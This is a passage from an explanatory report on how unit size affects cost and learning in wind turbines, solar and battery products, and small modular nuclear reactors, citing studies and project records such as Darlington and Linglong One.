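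*Recent trends* projects that China will still supply more than 80 percent of solar wafers and polysilicon in 2030, while the IEA's *Renewables’ global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds* forecasts concentration above 90 percent in the key stages. Either figure would leave most of the supply exposed to the Chinese government's decisions, which could give it a means of control.

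Buyers who avoid Chinese suppliers pay much more. In 2026 an average battery pack cost $88 per kilowatt-hour in China, $130 in Europe and $145 in North America, according to Yicai. The IEA's *Strengthening supply chains can improve resilience and reduce economic security risks* attributes over 40 percent of China's cost advantage over Europe in batteries to efficient manufacturing and automation, but 65 percent of the gap in wafers and polysilicon to energy and labour. Better automation could therefore make new battery factories outside China much more competitive. A polysilicon plant would also need cheap electricity, and in some places that means building power stations first.

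## Why wind turbines keep getting larger

Wind power began as a granular technology and has become lumpier over the past forty years. Manufacturers still make turbines in large numbers and installed 28,395 of them in 2025, with a combined capacity of 178 GW, according to GreenTech Lead's *Global Wind Turbine Installations Jump 23% in 2025*. But the average turbine installed that year was more than 100 times as powerful as a typical one from the mid-1980s. The industry chose to build larger turbines, although it could have kept copying a small one, as solar manufacturers did with the panel.

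### From 55 kilowatts to 26 megawatts

A modern 11 MW offshore turbine has about 200 times the capacity of one of the turbines that crowded the wind farms of Tehachapi, California, around 1985 (Musial 2024, *Scaling the Offshore Wind Industry and Optimizing Turbine Size*). The table gives typical turbine sizes since then and the largest prototypes. The oldest figures are approximate.

| Turbine | Rated power | Rotor diameter |
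|---|---|---|
| California, mid-1980s | 0.055 MW | 15 m |
| New US onshore turbines, 1998–1999 | 0.7 MW | 48 m |
| New US onshore turbines, 2024 | 3.5 MW | 137 m |
| Vestas turbine at He Dreiht, Germany, 2026 | 15 MW | 236 m |
| Siemens Gamesa prototype, Denmark, 2025 | 21.5 MW | 276 m |
| Dongfang prototype, China, 2025 | 26 MW | 310 m |

Ordinary turbines are much smaller than the prototypes. New ones averaged 6.2 MW onshore and 10.3 MW offshore in 2025, according to GWEC, the industry's trade association. China builds the largest turbines on land as well as at sea. S&P Global reports that rotor diameters on Chinese onshore orders in 2025 averaged nearly 220 metres, compared with about 170 metres elsewhere.

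American onshore turbines stayed near 2 MW for about a decade because their parts had to pass under bridges as low as 4.3 metres and suitable cranes were scarce. *Land-Based Wind Energy Technology Data Update* (Wiser, Millstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that they had reached only 3.5 MW by 2024. Offshore turbines travel by ship, so they kept growing.

### Four times the power for eight times the material

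The power a turbine takes from the wind is

*P* = ½*ρC*ₚ(π*D*²/4)*v*³

where *ρ* is the density of air, *C*ₚ is the share of the wind's energy that the rotor captures, *D* is the rotor diameter and *v* is the wind speed. Power therefore grows with the square of the diameter. If the shape stays the same, mass grows with the cube. Doubling the diameter gives four times the power for eight times the material, or twice as much material per kilowatt.

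This is the reverse of the saving on tanks and furnaces behind the six-tenths rule, and it gets worse in two ways as blades lengthen. The stress from a blade's own weight rises in proportion to its length, so beyond some size a blade enlarged without changing its design would break. A larger rotor also turns more slowly, because its tips can't move much faster than those of a small one. Delivering the power at a lower speed takes more torque, which grows with the cube of the diameter and requires a heavier shaft and generator.

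Designers have kept blade mass from growing as fast as the cube of rotor diameter by changing the blades' shape, using carbon fibre in the parts that carry most of the load, and adding controls that turn the blades to reduce the force of gusts. Taller towers also reach faster wind. *Impacts of turbine and plant upsizing on the levelized cost of energy* (Shields, Beiter and colleagues, 2021) fits a line to the blade masses of commercial turbines and published designs. The line gives 22 tonnes for a blade on a 151-metre rotor and 103 tonnes for one on a 277-metre rotor, where the cube rule would give 136 tonnes. Blade mass therefore grows roughly with the diameter to the power of 2.5, which is still faster than the area the rotor sweeps, which grows with the square. A 20 MW turbine needs about 40 percent more blade mass per megawatt than a 6 MW one.

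As turbines grow, the tower may become a larger problem than the blades. *Offshore Wind Turbine Tower Design and Optimization* (2025) describes a design study of turbines from 5 to 20 MW, in which the tower's share of total mass rose with size while the blades' share fell.

### Costs that count per turbine

Larger turbines have saved money because much of a wind farm's cost depends on the number of turbines. Each needs a foundation, a cable connection, days of work by an installation vessel, and service visits. A 1,000 MW offshore farm takes 500 turbines of 2 MW, 200 of 5 MW, or 67 of 15 MW. Turbines of 26 MW would reduce the number only to 39, so most of the possible saving from using fewer turbines has already happened.

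Per-turbine costs are especially high at sea. On land, the turbine accounts for about 58 percent of an American project's cost, based on the averages Wiser and colleagues report of $1,070 per kilowatt for the turbine and $1,850 for the whole project. Offshore, Shields and colleagues put the turbine's share at only about 30 percent. An offshore developer can accept a more expensive turbine if it means building fewer foundations.

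Shields and colleagues simulated building and running a 1,000 MW wind farm off the American Atlantic coast. Moving from 6 MW to 20 MW turbines cut the cost of everything except the turbines and general project expenses by 20.8 percent, from $1,103 to $874 per kilowatt. Operating costs fell by 33.6 percent, mainly because the farm needed fewer repair trips. They assumed that each turbine needs a major replacement about once every nine years, using a vessel that costs at least $225,000 a day. A farm of 6 MW turbines would therefore need about 18 replacements a year, compared with five or six for 20 MW turbines.

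These results depend on generous assumptions. In the model, turbines cost $1,300 per kilowatt at every size, and larger ones break down no more often than smaller ones. An 18 percent rise in turbine prices per kilowatt would cancel the saving on construction but not the saving on repairs. The model also relies on an installation vessel that didn't exist when the study appeared.

Mehta, Zaaijer and von Terzi (2024), in *Drivers for optimum sizing of wind turbines for offshore wind farms*, criticise the assumption of a fixed turbine price and instead let the turbine's cost rise with its mass. On that basis, a 16 MW turbine with a 236-metre rotor produces the cheapest electricity for a 1,000 MW farm in the North Sea. However, a wide range of designs, including most of the largest turbines on offer, produces electricity within 1 percent of the lowest cost.

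The flatness of the cost curve matters more than the exact figure of 16 MW, because past predictions about turbine size have proved wrong. One earlier study in Shields and colleagues' review concluded that turbines above 10 MW wouldn't be viable, but the average offshore turbine installed in 2025 was larger than that. If several sizes cost nearly the same, manufacturers could settle on one and lose very little.

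Using fewer, larger turbines can also speed up installation. One vessel, carrying six sets of parts per trip, installed all 100 of the 14 MW turbines at Britain's Sofia wind farm between March 2025 and June 2026, or one every four and a half days (Butler, 2026, *RWE completes installation of all turbines at Sofia offshore wind farm*). At that pace, installing the same capacity in 5 MW turbines would have taken nearly three and a half years, though lighter turbines would probably go up somewhat faster.

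### What the race for size has cost

Manufacturers have paid heavily for bringing out new models quickly. In 2023 Siemens Energy set aside about €1.6 billion to deal with quality problems in its newer onshore turbines, including faults in blades and main bearings. It lost €4.6 billion that year. In July 2024 a 107-metre blade broke on a 13 MW GE Vernova turbine at the Vineyard Wind project and scattered debris on Nantucket's beaches. GE Vernova blamed poor bonding at the factory, and work on the project stopped for months. These cases show how expensive it is to find a fault after a new model has gone into production, but they don't prove that large turbines are inherently unreliable, because a manufacturing fault can occur in a blade of any size.

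Larger turbines also need larger ships and ports. The vessel at Denmark's Thor wind farm carries three turbines per trip, half as many as the vessel at Sofia, according to Offshore Engineer's *First Turbine Goes Up at Denmark’s Thor Offshore Wind Farm* (2026). A new installation vessel takes two to three years from design to service, and by then its crane may be too small for the latest turbines. Musial cites a late-2024 count of 20 such vessels under construction in China and one in the United States. He also cites an industry estimate that ports need $36 billion of investment to handle 15 MW turbines.

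Larger turbines also lead to shorter production runs. Musial describes a new model maturing in five stages, from a single prototype to more than 1,000 units, when factory methods and suppliers are well established. Reaching 1,000 units takes 2 GW of orders for a 2 MW turbine but 15 GW for a 15 MW turbine, nearly a fifth of the world's offshore wind capacity at the end of 2024. A manufacturer that replaces its model every few years may never reach the last stage.

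Some Western companies have decided to stop making their turbines larger, at least for now. GE Vernova dropped a planned 18 MW turbine in 2024 and offered a version of about 15.5 MW instead. New York then ended negotiations with three projects, totalling about 4 GW, that had planned to use the larger turbine. Vestas has argued for staying with its 15 MW model. But Siemens Gamesa is testing a 21.5 MW prototype, and Chinese manufacturers are pursuing even larger turbines.

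### Whether growth slowed learning

Pratama and colleagues estimate that, for onshore wind, doubling unit size saves 13.5 percent and doubling the number of units saves 4.7 percent. As a rough test, suppose an industry builds 120 GW as 20,000 turbines of 6 MW instead of 60,000 turbines of 2 MW. The larger size saves about 20 percent, while building fewer units forgoes a saving of about 7 percent. Overall, the large turbines cost 14 percent less.

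On these figures, making turbines larger was the right choice. But manufacturers kept changing their product, so the 4.7 percent learning rate may be low because they had little repetition to learn from. If a stable design had achieved a learning rate of 20 percent, which is typical of solar panels, the small turbines would have been cheaper than the large ones.

The industry's history gives some support to this suspicion. Musial points out that the first 5 MW offshore prototype went up in 2005, but sustained cost reductions began only in 2015, once turbines of about that size were in commercial production. He calls the setback that comes with each new size "learning loss". His diagram of this loss is theoretical and not based on measurements. Other things also changed around 2015, such as auctions becoming more competitive.

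American onshore wind looks like the opposite case. Between 2009 and 2022, costs fell by 63 percent while national capacity grew sixfold, and turbine ratings changed little for much of that time. Those figures imply a learning rate of 32 percent, which is too high because American buyers benefited from turbines built for the rest of the world and turbine prices were unusually high around 2009. *LCOE and Value Assessment of Larger Rotors and Taller Towers* (Bolinger, Millstein and Lantz, 2020) also shows that rotors kept growing even when generators didn't. Nobody has tested freezing a turbine design for twenty years, so how much learning the industry gave up by changing designs remains uncertain.

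The argument that turbines should stop growing now is stronger than the argument that their past growth was a mistake. At the 11.5 percent learning rate that Musial assumes for floating offshore wind, two doublings of production would cut costs by 22 percent. Shields and colleagues find about the same saving, 23.6 percent, from making turbines more than three times as large and farms five times as large.

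Large products can benefit from repetition. American shipyards built 2,710 Liberty cargo ships between 1941 and 1945. The first took 244 days, and by 1943 the average was 39 days. Musial notes that the floating hull for a 15 MW turbine is similar in weight and price to one of these ships, and that 2,710 hulls would support about 40 GW of turbines. Building that many hulls to one design would take a commitment that no offshore wind market outside China has yet made.

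### Panels, battery containers and inverters

Other granular products have grown too, though usually without needing new ships or ports. An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. A string inverter serves a few rows of panels, while a central inverter serves a large block. The sizes below are approximate and typical of large projects.

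| Product | Earlier size | Size in the mid-2020s | Main limit on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panel | 250 W, 1.6 m² (2012) | 600 W, 2.7 m² | Two people have to lift it |
| Battery in a 20-foot container | 3 MWh (2021) | 5–6 MWh | Weight limits on roads |
| String inverter | 20 kW (2012) | 350 kW | Lifting and replacement by a small crew |
| Central inverter | 0.5–1 MW (2012) | 4–5 MW | Transport by truck |

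Inverters have grown proportionally more than wind turbines over the same years, but even a large one fits on a truck. Much of the growth in panel output and battery capacity came from better cells. A panel now produces 2.4 times as much power as before with only about 1.7 times the area, and battery makers fit more energy into the same steel box.

Solar panel makers have also found it easier to stop making their product larger. In 2023 nine large manufacturers agreed on a standard panel size of 2,382 by 1,134 millimetres. Battery makers can get around the transport weight limit by splitting the product. The Chinese manufacturer CATL sells a 9 MWh system that is transported in two halves, each under 36 tonnes.

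A simple formula helps explain when a granular technology drifts towards larger units. Suppose each unit has a capacity *s* and adds a fixed cost *A* for its foundation, connection and visits, whatever its size. Suppose also that the machine itself costs *Bsᵏ* per megawatt. The total cost per megawatt is then

*A*/*s* + *Bsᵏ*

This is lowest when the fixed cost per unit equals *k* times the cost of the machine. If a turbine's cost follows the square and cube rule exactly, *k* is 0.5, so enlarging the turbine pays until the fixed cost is half the turbine's cost. If cost follows the blade masses above, *k* is nearer 0.3, and it pays to enlarge the turbine further. For a panel, *k* is close to zero, because doubling the area takes about twice the glass and silicon. Even a small fixed cost then favours a larger panel, until it becomes too heavy to lift.

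Units are therefore likely to drift larger when they stand together on one site, each needs expensive work outside the factory, and roads or cranes can still handle a larger one. Cheaper work on site would favor smaller units. If automated vessels and repair crews halved the fixed cost per turbine, the best turbine size would fall by about 40 percent, and more of the work would move back to the factory.

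## Small modular reactors and their construction record

Small modular reactors (SMRs) are an attempt to add nuclear capacity in smaller units. Their developers expect faster construction because crews can prepare the site while a factory builds the modules. They also expect costs to fall because the factory repeats the same work. No Western company has finished an SMR yet. Russia and China have built a few, which took at least as long to build as large reactors usually do.

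Small size also allows a simpler design. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and most large ones need pumps and backup power to remove it. A smaller core produces less heat, so some designs can rely on the natural circulation of water. *Small Modular Reactors in Denmark* (Ikonen, Lindroos and colleagues, 2026), a review for the Danish Energy Agency, describes designs that also put the steam generators inside the reactor vessel, which removes large pipes that could break. Smaller vessels also have more potential suppliers. The few forges that can make the largest ones produce only about four a year, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an American group that promotes nuclear power.

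Like wind turbines, small reactors have been getting larger. The American company NuScale enlarged its module from 50 to 77 megawatts, and its competitor Holtec moved from a 160-megawatt design to a 300-megawatt one. Rolls-Royce markets its 470-megawatt design as a small modular reactor.

### How many small reactors it takes to match a large one

With a scaling exponent of 0.6, a 300-megawatt reactor costs 1.74 times as much per kilowatt as a 1,200-megawatt one, since it is a quarter of the size and 4^0.4 is 1.74. If its learning rate is 10 percent, the *n*th small reactor costs

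1.74 · *n*^(−0.152)

times as much per kilowatt as the first large one. This falls to 1 after about 38 small reactors, or 11,400 megawatts. The table shows how the number changes with both assumptions.

| Learning rate | Exponent 0.6 | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 1,800 | 276 | 42 |
| 10% | 38 | 15 | 6 |
| 15% | 11 | 6 | 3 |

All nine results are compatible with published estimates. In *Cost Projections of Small Modular Reactors*, Nøland, Hjelmeland and Korpås collected SMR learning rates of 2 to 16 percent and scaling exponents of 0.4 to 0.85. They ran the same test against a 1,000-megawatt reactor and found that parity takes 24 units in the middle case. Nobody has measured a learning rate for SMRs, so these rates are all forecasts.

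The test is also too easy, because it compares the 38th small reactor with the first large one. If both industries instead build the same total capacity and large reactors have a learning rate of 5 percent, small reactors reach parity after about 330 units, or 98 gigawatts, a quarter of the world's present nuclear capacity. If the learning rate for large reactors is 8 percent, parity requires as much capacity as some 50,000 large reactors, so in practice small reactors would never reach it.

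The 8 percent figure comes from *Navigating Economies of Scale and Multiples for Nuclear-Powered Data Centers*, a 2024 Idaho National Laboratory study by Hanna, Abou-Jaoude and colleagues. They assume learning rates of 9.5 percent for SMRs and 12.6 percent for microreactors, which have a capacity below about 50 megawatts. In one example, the first SMR costs 20 percent more per kilowatt than a large reactor, and the learning rates are 10 percent for SMRs and 8 percent for large reactors. Total spending on the two is then equal once a customer needs about 6,000 megawatts, or 20 SMRs. But a 20 percent premium implies a scaling exponent of 0.85, which is at the favourable end of the published range. With an exponent of 0.6, the premium would be 62 percent, and SMRs would remain more expensive at any realistic level of demand.

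The smaller need for backup could still matter to a data centre powered entirely by its own reactors. Hanna and colleagues show that one large reactor would need a second to cover the weeks when it stops to refuel, while eight small ones refuelling in turn would lose only an eighth of their output at a time.

Faster construction lowers the cost of SMRs, but not by enough on its own to cancel a premium of 74 percent. Nøland and colleagues cite median construction times of 4.6 years for SMRs and 6.8 years for large reactors. With 7 percent interest and spending spread evenly over construction, the shorter time saves about 8 percent of the total cost. If the small reactor took three years and the large one ten, the saving would be 22 percent.

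### Why costs rose in France and the United States

Nuclear power's history of rising costs is one of the main arguments for small reactors. Jessica Lovering of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance reviews this history in the group's report on reactor size. In her earlier analysis of eight countries, those with the largest savings from building larger reactors also had the fastest-rising costs. Delays and added complexity may therefore have cancelled out the savings.

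If large reactors don't get cheaper with experience, small ones only have to match a fixed cost, as in the first version of the parity test. But the same history could mean that experience doesn't lower the cost of nuclear construction in general. Stricter safety rules, scarce skilled labour and poor site management would affect small reactors too. Research that Lovering cites attributes over half the cost increase for standardised American designs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect causes such as low labour productivity.

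In France, reactor construction costs rose mainly when the industry moved to a new and larger model, and they changed little while it repeated the same one. In the United States, many utilities ordered many different designs, but one early study found that costs still fell by about 10 percent each time an engineering firm doubled the number of reactors it had built. These findings, along with the falling costs in South Korea and China, support using standard designs and experienced builders more than they support building small reactors.

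Large reactors have also spread quickly. Lovering cites a 2016 study which found that countries such as Sweden and France added more clean electricity per person in their best nuclear decade than Denmark, Germany or California had added with renewables. That comparison predates most of the growth in solar power, but it shows that a determined country can build large plants fast.

### Estimates of what small reactors will cost

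Most developers' cost targets are far below independent estimates. According to Ikonen and colleagues, several developers aim for about €3.1 million per megawatt once they are building in series, while independent estimates for the same stage range from about €5 million to €8 million. Estimates for first units range from €6 million to €16 million. For many estimates, it is unclear whether they include site preparation, cooling systems and other buildings.

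Ikonen and colleagues conclude that it is probably 10 to 15 years too early for trustworthy projections of SMR costs. Their own central estimate falls from €9.1 million per megawatt in 2035 to €7.3 million in 2050, assuming Western countries have built 30 gigawatts by then, equivalent to a hundred 300-megawatt reactors. The average published estimate for a large reactor around 2030 is about €7.2 million per megawatt, so on these figures SMRs would not reach a similar cost until mid-century.

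One reason for the slow decline is that learning is applied to only part of the plant. Thirty percent of the investment is treated as civil works, such as excavation and concrete, where productivity improves by about 1 percent a year however many reactors are built. If that 30 percent never got cheaper, the number of reactors in the parity test would rise from 38 to about 475.

Orders may also be spread across too many designs. An international database lists 119 small reactor designs, and Ikonen and colleagues think five to ten Western ones could reach series production in the 2030s. They cite an International Energy Agency forecast of 6 to 40 gigawatts of SMRs in advanced economies by 2040. Even 40 gigawatts, split among ten designs, would be only about 13 reactors of each. At a learning rate of 10 percent, the thirteenth would still cost 18 percent more per kilowatt than the first large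 reactor.

The most pessimistic result comes from a 2023 study by Steigerwald and colleagues. According to Rao, Kaffine and Hodge (2026) in *The consequences of high SMR operating costs in electricity markets*, the study compared developers' cost estimates with estimates from production theory and found that no SMR design would be competitive or profitable. Nøland and Hjelmeland have argued that the study's cost model uses inaccurate assumptions.

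### Fuel and running costs

Rao and colleagues argue that the debate focuses too much on construction. They simulated 22 designs selling electricity hour by hour, accepting the developers' advertised construction costs. When the electricity price falls below a reactor's fuel and other variable costs, the reactor reduces its output to 40 percent but can't switch off, so it loses money. In most price scenarios, almost none of the designs repay their construction cost within their lifetimes from electricity sales alone.

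They put the average fuel cost of the small designs at $23.69 per megawatt-hour, compared with $9 to $11 for large reactors. Small cores tend to use fuel less efficiently because more neutrons escape. Some designs also need uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent or ceramic-coated fuel particles, and few factories make either. Other operating costs bring the average to $45.50 per megawatt-hour, which is more than the average electricity price in five of the six scenarios they highlight.

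However, this average is a poor guide to the leading designs. The six that Rao and colleagues examine most closely have an average fuel cost of only about $11. The other inputs vary implausibly, with yearly fixed costs ranging from $22,000 per megawatt for one design to $633,000 for another. Rao and colleagues report that the Rolls-Royce reactor wouldn't pay for itself even if construction were free, but they assume its fixed costs are $68 per megawatt-hour, about three times what they assume for a large American reactor.

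Other reviews don't find the same disadvantage. Ikonen and colleagues find no clear difference between the published operating costs of small and large reactors. Nøland and colleagues use median operating costs of $32 per megawatt-hour for small reactors and $37 for large ones. So unusual fuel will probably make some designs expensive to run, but there is little evidence that small reactors in general will cost more to run than large ones.

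A new fuel can add to the cost of a first plant. The 80-megawatt reactor from the American developer X-energy, for example, uses coated fuel that existing factories can't make. Ikonen and colleagues report that the estimated cost of the company's first project rose from €10 million per megawatt in 2020–21 to €20 million in 2023. Both figures include a fuel factory that could supply many later reactors, so they overstate the cost of the reactor by an unknown amount.

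### What builders have achieved so far

The dates for the Russian plant and China's gas-cooled reactor below are approximate.

| Project | Capacity | Start of construction | Planned opening | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akademik Lomonosov, Russia | 70 MW (two reactors) | 2007 | 2010 | Opened in 2020 |
| HTR-PM, China | 210 MW (two reactors) | 2012 | 2017 | Opened in 2023 |
| NuScale, Idaho | 462 MW (six reactors) | None | 2030 | Cancelled in 2023 |
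| Linglong One, China | 125 MW | July 2021 | First half of 2026 | Still under construction |
| Darlington 1, Canada | 300 MW | May 2025 | October 2030 | Owner expects to miss the date |

The Akademik Lomonosov, a barge with two reactors adapted from those in Russian icebreakers, supplies the Arctic town of Pevek. A shipyard is about as close to a factory as any reactor builder has come, and the designers had decades of experience with similar reactors, but the project still took 13 years. Part of the delay came from moving the work to another shipyard and from that yard's financial trouble, so the case is better evidence about the project's management than about building reactors in shipyards.

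The HTR-PM uses helium instead of water to carry heat from its two reactors to a single turbine. China took 11 years to complete it, but often finishes a large reactor in five or six. The HTR-PM is weak evidence of how small size affects construction time, because its technology was much less familiar than that of a water-cooled reactor.

NuScale's project came closest to a commercial sale in the United States. A group of Utah towns and utilities planned to buy power from six reactors at Idaho National Laboratory. Ikonen and colleagues report that the estimated cost rose from €4.2 million per megawatt in 2018 to €19.3 million in 2023. Over the same period the plant shrank from 720 to 462 megawatts, which spread the fixed costs over fewer megawatts. The target electricity price rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even with federal subsidies, and too few customers signed up.

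Linglong One can be compared unusually directly with large reactors because its owner, China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), is building them on the same site. Construction of the large Changjiang 3 reactor began in March 2021, according to Rambler's *Китайский реактор впервые запустил управляемую ядерную реакцию*. The reactor achieved its first chain reaction on 10 July 2026, as Chip.pl's *Chińczycy nie oglądają się za siebie i uruchamiają kolejny reaktor* (2026) also reports. Commercial operation should follow in 2027, according to TechNews' *中國海南昌江核電 3 號機組首次達臨界，預期 2027 年商轉* (2026).

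Work on China's Linglong One reactor began on 13 July 2021, and it was still under construction in November 2026, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In December 2025, a CNNC official expected it to open in the first half of 2026, according to OKDIARIO's *China switched on a mini nuclear reactor only 14 meters tall*. World Nuclear News' *Hot testing of Chinese SMR under way* reported in October 2026 that engineers were testing the reactor's systems at operating temperature and pressure.

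Changjiang 3, a large reactor, took five years and four months to reach its first chain reaction. Linglong One, with about a ninth of the capacity, has now taken as long without a reported start. The two differ in more than size, since Linglong One is the first of its design and Chinese companies had already built several reactors like Changjiang 3. But the comparison shows that a small reactor can take as long to build as a large one, even for an experienced builder.

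### Darlington's first reactor

The Darlington project in Ontario is the most important test of small modular reactors in the West. Ontario Power Generation plans to build four BWRX-300s there, each a 300-megawatt reactor designed by GE Vernova Hitachi. In May 2025 the province approved a budget of C$20.9 billion for all four. The first was to cost C$7.7 billion, including systems that all four will share. At the exchange rate in World Nuclear News' *OPG set to revise timeline and cost of first SMR unit* (2026), that is about US$18,000 per kilowatt for the first reactor and US$12,500 averaged across all four.

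In November 2026 the utility announced that it no longer expected to finish the first reactor within that budget or by October 2030. It blamed GE Vernova Hitachi's unfinished engineering, which was affecting construction and suppliers. GE Vernova Hitachi replied that procurement, construction, inflation and geopolitical risks had also contributed. The utility expects to complete most of its new cost and schedule assessment by mid-2027, so the size of the overrun is still unknown.

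In *OPG Acknowledges the West's First SMR is Behind Schedule*, Keefer (2026), a Canadian supporter of nuclear power, explains why late engineering is expensive. A change to an earthquake calculation can alter the supports, then the pipes, then the position of equipment. Crews have to wait for new drawings or risk building something they will have to tear out. He adds that several senior engineers have left and that GE Vernova Hitachi is also working for other customers. He infers much of this from outside the project, but the utility's own statement supports the main point. Faster design work, perhaps by AI systems, might prevent such delays on later projects.

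Darlington was already expensive before the announcement. Rambler puts the cost of the two large reactors at Changjiang at about $5.9 billion, or roughly $2,700 per kilowatt. Darlington's first reactor would have cost nearly seven times as much per kilowatt on its original budget. The two figures may not cover the same items, and wages are higher in Canada. Still, the difference between countries appears much larger than any plausible effect of reactor size.

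### Modules and factory production

Modular construction and factory production are different, though supporters of SMRs often treat them as the same thing. In modular construction, workshops prefabricate large sections, and crews join them on site. In factory production, a plant turns out nearly complete reactors one after another, as it would cars or aircraft. Lovering notes that nobody has built commercial power reactors in a factory, so there is no evidence that reactors would achieve the learning rates that factories achieve with other products.

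Darlington mainly uses modular construction. In April 2026 crews lowered a prefabricated foundation module 35 metres into the shaft where the reactor building will stand. They had to dig the shaft first, and still have to build much of the plant around it. Using modules doesn't guarantee a short or cheap project. The two AP1000 reactors at Vogtle in Georgia also used large prefabricated modules, some of which arrived late or with defects, and the reactors opened about seven years late and $17 billion over budget.

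In a model by Stewart and Shirvan, which Lovering summarises, a plant with one small boiling-water reactor needed the least labour on site and was the least vulnerable to delay. A plant with several small reactors in a shared cooling pool was the most vulnerable, more so even than large reactors, because crews had to build the enormous pool first. Stewart concluded that modules don't reduce capital cost by themselves, but make it easier to learn from repetition.

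A reactor factory would need a large and steady flow of orders. One that made a 300-megawatt reactor every month would produce 3.6 gigawatts of capacity a year. At that rate, it could meet the International Energy Agency's low forecast for advanced economies up to 2040 in 20 months, and the high forecast in 11 years. Investors are unlikely to pay for such a factory before it has orders, but buyers want the low price that only the factory could offer. Governments could break this deadlock by ordering a large series of one design, much as France did with large reactors.

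### Microreactors

Microreactors are better suited to factory production, because a truck could carry some of them nearly complete. The scaling rule is a poor guide to their cost, because many of them use different equipment from large reactors, such as sealed heat pipes instead of pumps. Lovering cites one estimate that used the rule to get $48,100 per kilowatt for a 10-megawatt reactor, and another of $172,000 per kilowatt for a 3-megawatt one. Estimates that add up the costs of the parts suggest the first microreactors will cost three to four times as much per kilowatt as a large reactor.

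Mass production could in principle offset the higher cost per kilowatt of small reactors. Hanna and colleagues calculate that 1,000 reactors of 1 megawatt would cost the same in total as one large reactor if the first cost 2.4 times as much per kilowatt and the learning rate were 10 percent. With a learning rate of about 16 percent, the first could cost 4.3 times as much. Small reactors that start at three to four times the cost per kilowatt of a large one could therefore match its cost, but only if the manufacturer sells hundreds of units and learns faster than most forecasters assume.

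Running costs could be a larger obstacle. In Hanna and colleagues' middle case, operating a microreactor costs $113 per megawatt-hour, about three times as much as operating a large reactor. But *Evaluation of Nuclear Microreactor Cost-competitiveness in Current Electricity Markets* (2025) estimates a median total cost, including construction, of $61 per megawatt-hour for a reactor of roughly 12 to 20 megawatts. The two estimates can't both be right for the same kind of plant, and no commercial microreactor exists to show which is closer. The most likely early customers are mines, military bases and remote towns that now burn expensive diesel.

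Developers promise short delivery times. According to Ikonen and colleagues, the American company Last Energy offers a 20-megawatt reactor within 24 months and by early 2026 had agreements for more than 80 of them across Europe, though it had not yet built one.

### Licensing a product instead of a plant

Regulators traditionally review each nuclear plant as a separate project. SMR developers want them to approve a standard design once, so that each later site needs only a review of local conditions. American regulators have approved the 50- and 77-megawatt versions of NuScale's reactor. Canada has licensed the construction of one BWRX-300, and Britain is conducting its own roughly four-year review of the design. Countries still decide separately what to accept from one another's reviews, so a company cannot yet certify a reactor once and sell it anywhere.

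American licensing fees favour large plants. Lovering gives typical totals of $54 million to certify a design, $32 million for a combined construction and operating licence and $12 million for an early site permit. Together these fees add $49 per kilowatt to the cost of a 2,000-megawatt plant, but $19,600 per kilowatt to that of a single 5-megawatt reactor. Later copies can share the cost of certification, and a 2024 law cut the hourly fee for advanced reactors by 55 percent. The site-related charges would still make a single microreactor very expensive unless regulators also simplified the reviews behind them.

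Some rules have already changed to reflect the smaller amount of radioactive material in a small reactor. American plants have traditionally needed emergency plans covering a 10-mile radius. In 2022 regulators accepted a method from NuScale that could shrink this area to the plant's own site. Reactors could then be built much closer to factories and towns, where they could also sell heat.

However, standard licences may slow learning through design changes, because a reactor manufacturer may need new approval for a change that affects safety. It can still improve its tools and methods, but larger design changes would have to wait for a new version. French and American data that Lovering cites suggest this delay might matter little, because design changes tended to raise costs.

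### What later reactors would have to show

Supporters reply that first units prove little, since the case for SMRs has always depended on later copies. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats Darlington's overrun as conclusive. But a first reactor can be built quickly. Lovering reports that Japan completed its first Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a 1,300-megawatt unit, in 3.2 years.

The more expensive the first reactor is, the more reactors must also be built before learning brings the cost down to a given level. In 2018 the estimate for a BWRX-300 was €3.4 million per megawatt in today's money, according to Ikonen and colleagues. By 2025 the estimate for Darlington's first reactor was €13.9 million per megawatt, although this included interest and future inflation. Cutting the cost to the 2018 estimate through learning alone would take about 80 reactors at a learning rate of 20 percent,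 and more than 10,000 at 10 percent.

Darlington's next three reactors will give the first useful evidence. Before the overrun, the fourth reactor was expected to cost €9.6 million per megawatt, 31 percent less than the first. That implies a learning rate of about 17 percent, well above what Ikonen and colleagues assume for the industry. Part of the saving would come from one crew moving directly from one reactor to the next, which a buyer of a single reactor elsewhere wouldn't get. If the first reactor's cost rises sharply, the fourth could cost much less than the first and still exceed its original budget, so the final cost matters as much as the rate of improvement.

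A second site would show whether the savings can be repeated elsewhere. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, received a US construction permit for a BWRX-300 at Clinch River in September 2026, according to Keefer. It hasn't yet made a final decision to invest, and it wants the design to be more than 95 percent complete before construction starts. The reactor's projected cost is €16.6 million per megawatt, more than Darlington's first reactor, so the TVA evidently doesn't yet expect to benefit much from Canada's experience.

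In March 2026 the American and Japanese governments advanced plans for about ten more BWRX-300s in Tennessee and Alabama. Together with the reactors at Darlington and Clinch River, these would make 15 of one design. At a learning rate of 5 percent, the fifteenth would cost 18 percent less than the first, and at 15 percent it would cost 47 percent less. The gap between those two outcomes should be large enough to see despite inflation and differences between sites. To attribute the savings to learning, builders would also have to show that each reactor takes less time and fewer hours of on-site labor than the last, since costs could fall for unrelated reasons such as cheaper steel.

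Even in a successful programme, reactor builders would learn slowly compared with makers of granular technologies. Going from one reactor to 32 takes five doublings. If each batch took four years and builders finished it before starting the next, they would reach 32 reactors 20 years after the first one opened. They could save time by starting batches early, but they would then repeat mistakes they hadn't yet discovered.

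## Processes that stay large in metals, ammonia and chips

Steel, aluminium, ammonia and chips come from some of the largest plants in industry, and a fast industrial build-up would need more of all four. These plants stay large for three reasons. Some equipment works worse at small scale because of physics; a small furnace, for example, loses more heat per tonne. Some tools are so expensive and so hard to divide into smaller units that their owners need high output to keep them busy. A large plant can also spread the cost of shared services and labour, such as a power supply or a night shift, over more output.

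Physical law only partly explains why these plants are large. Heat loss sets a minimum size for a blast furnace, but a furnace about 1/500 the size of the best commercial ones can work well. Commercial furnaces are larger mainly because size saves capital and labour. Aluminium smelters are large because their cells share a power supply, and advanced chip factories are large because of their tools. Ammonia plants, like the plants that make polysilicon for solar panels, are large for a mixture of reasons.

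### Blast furnaces and the heat they lose

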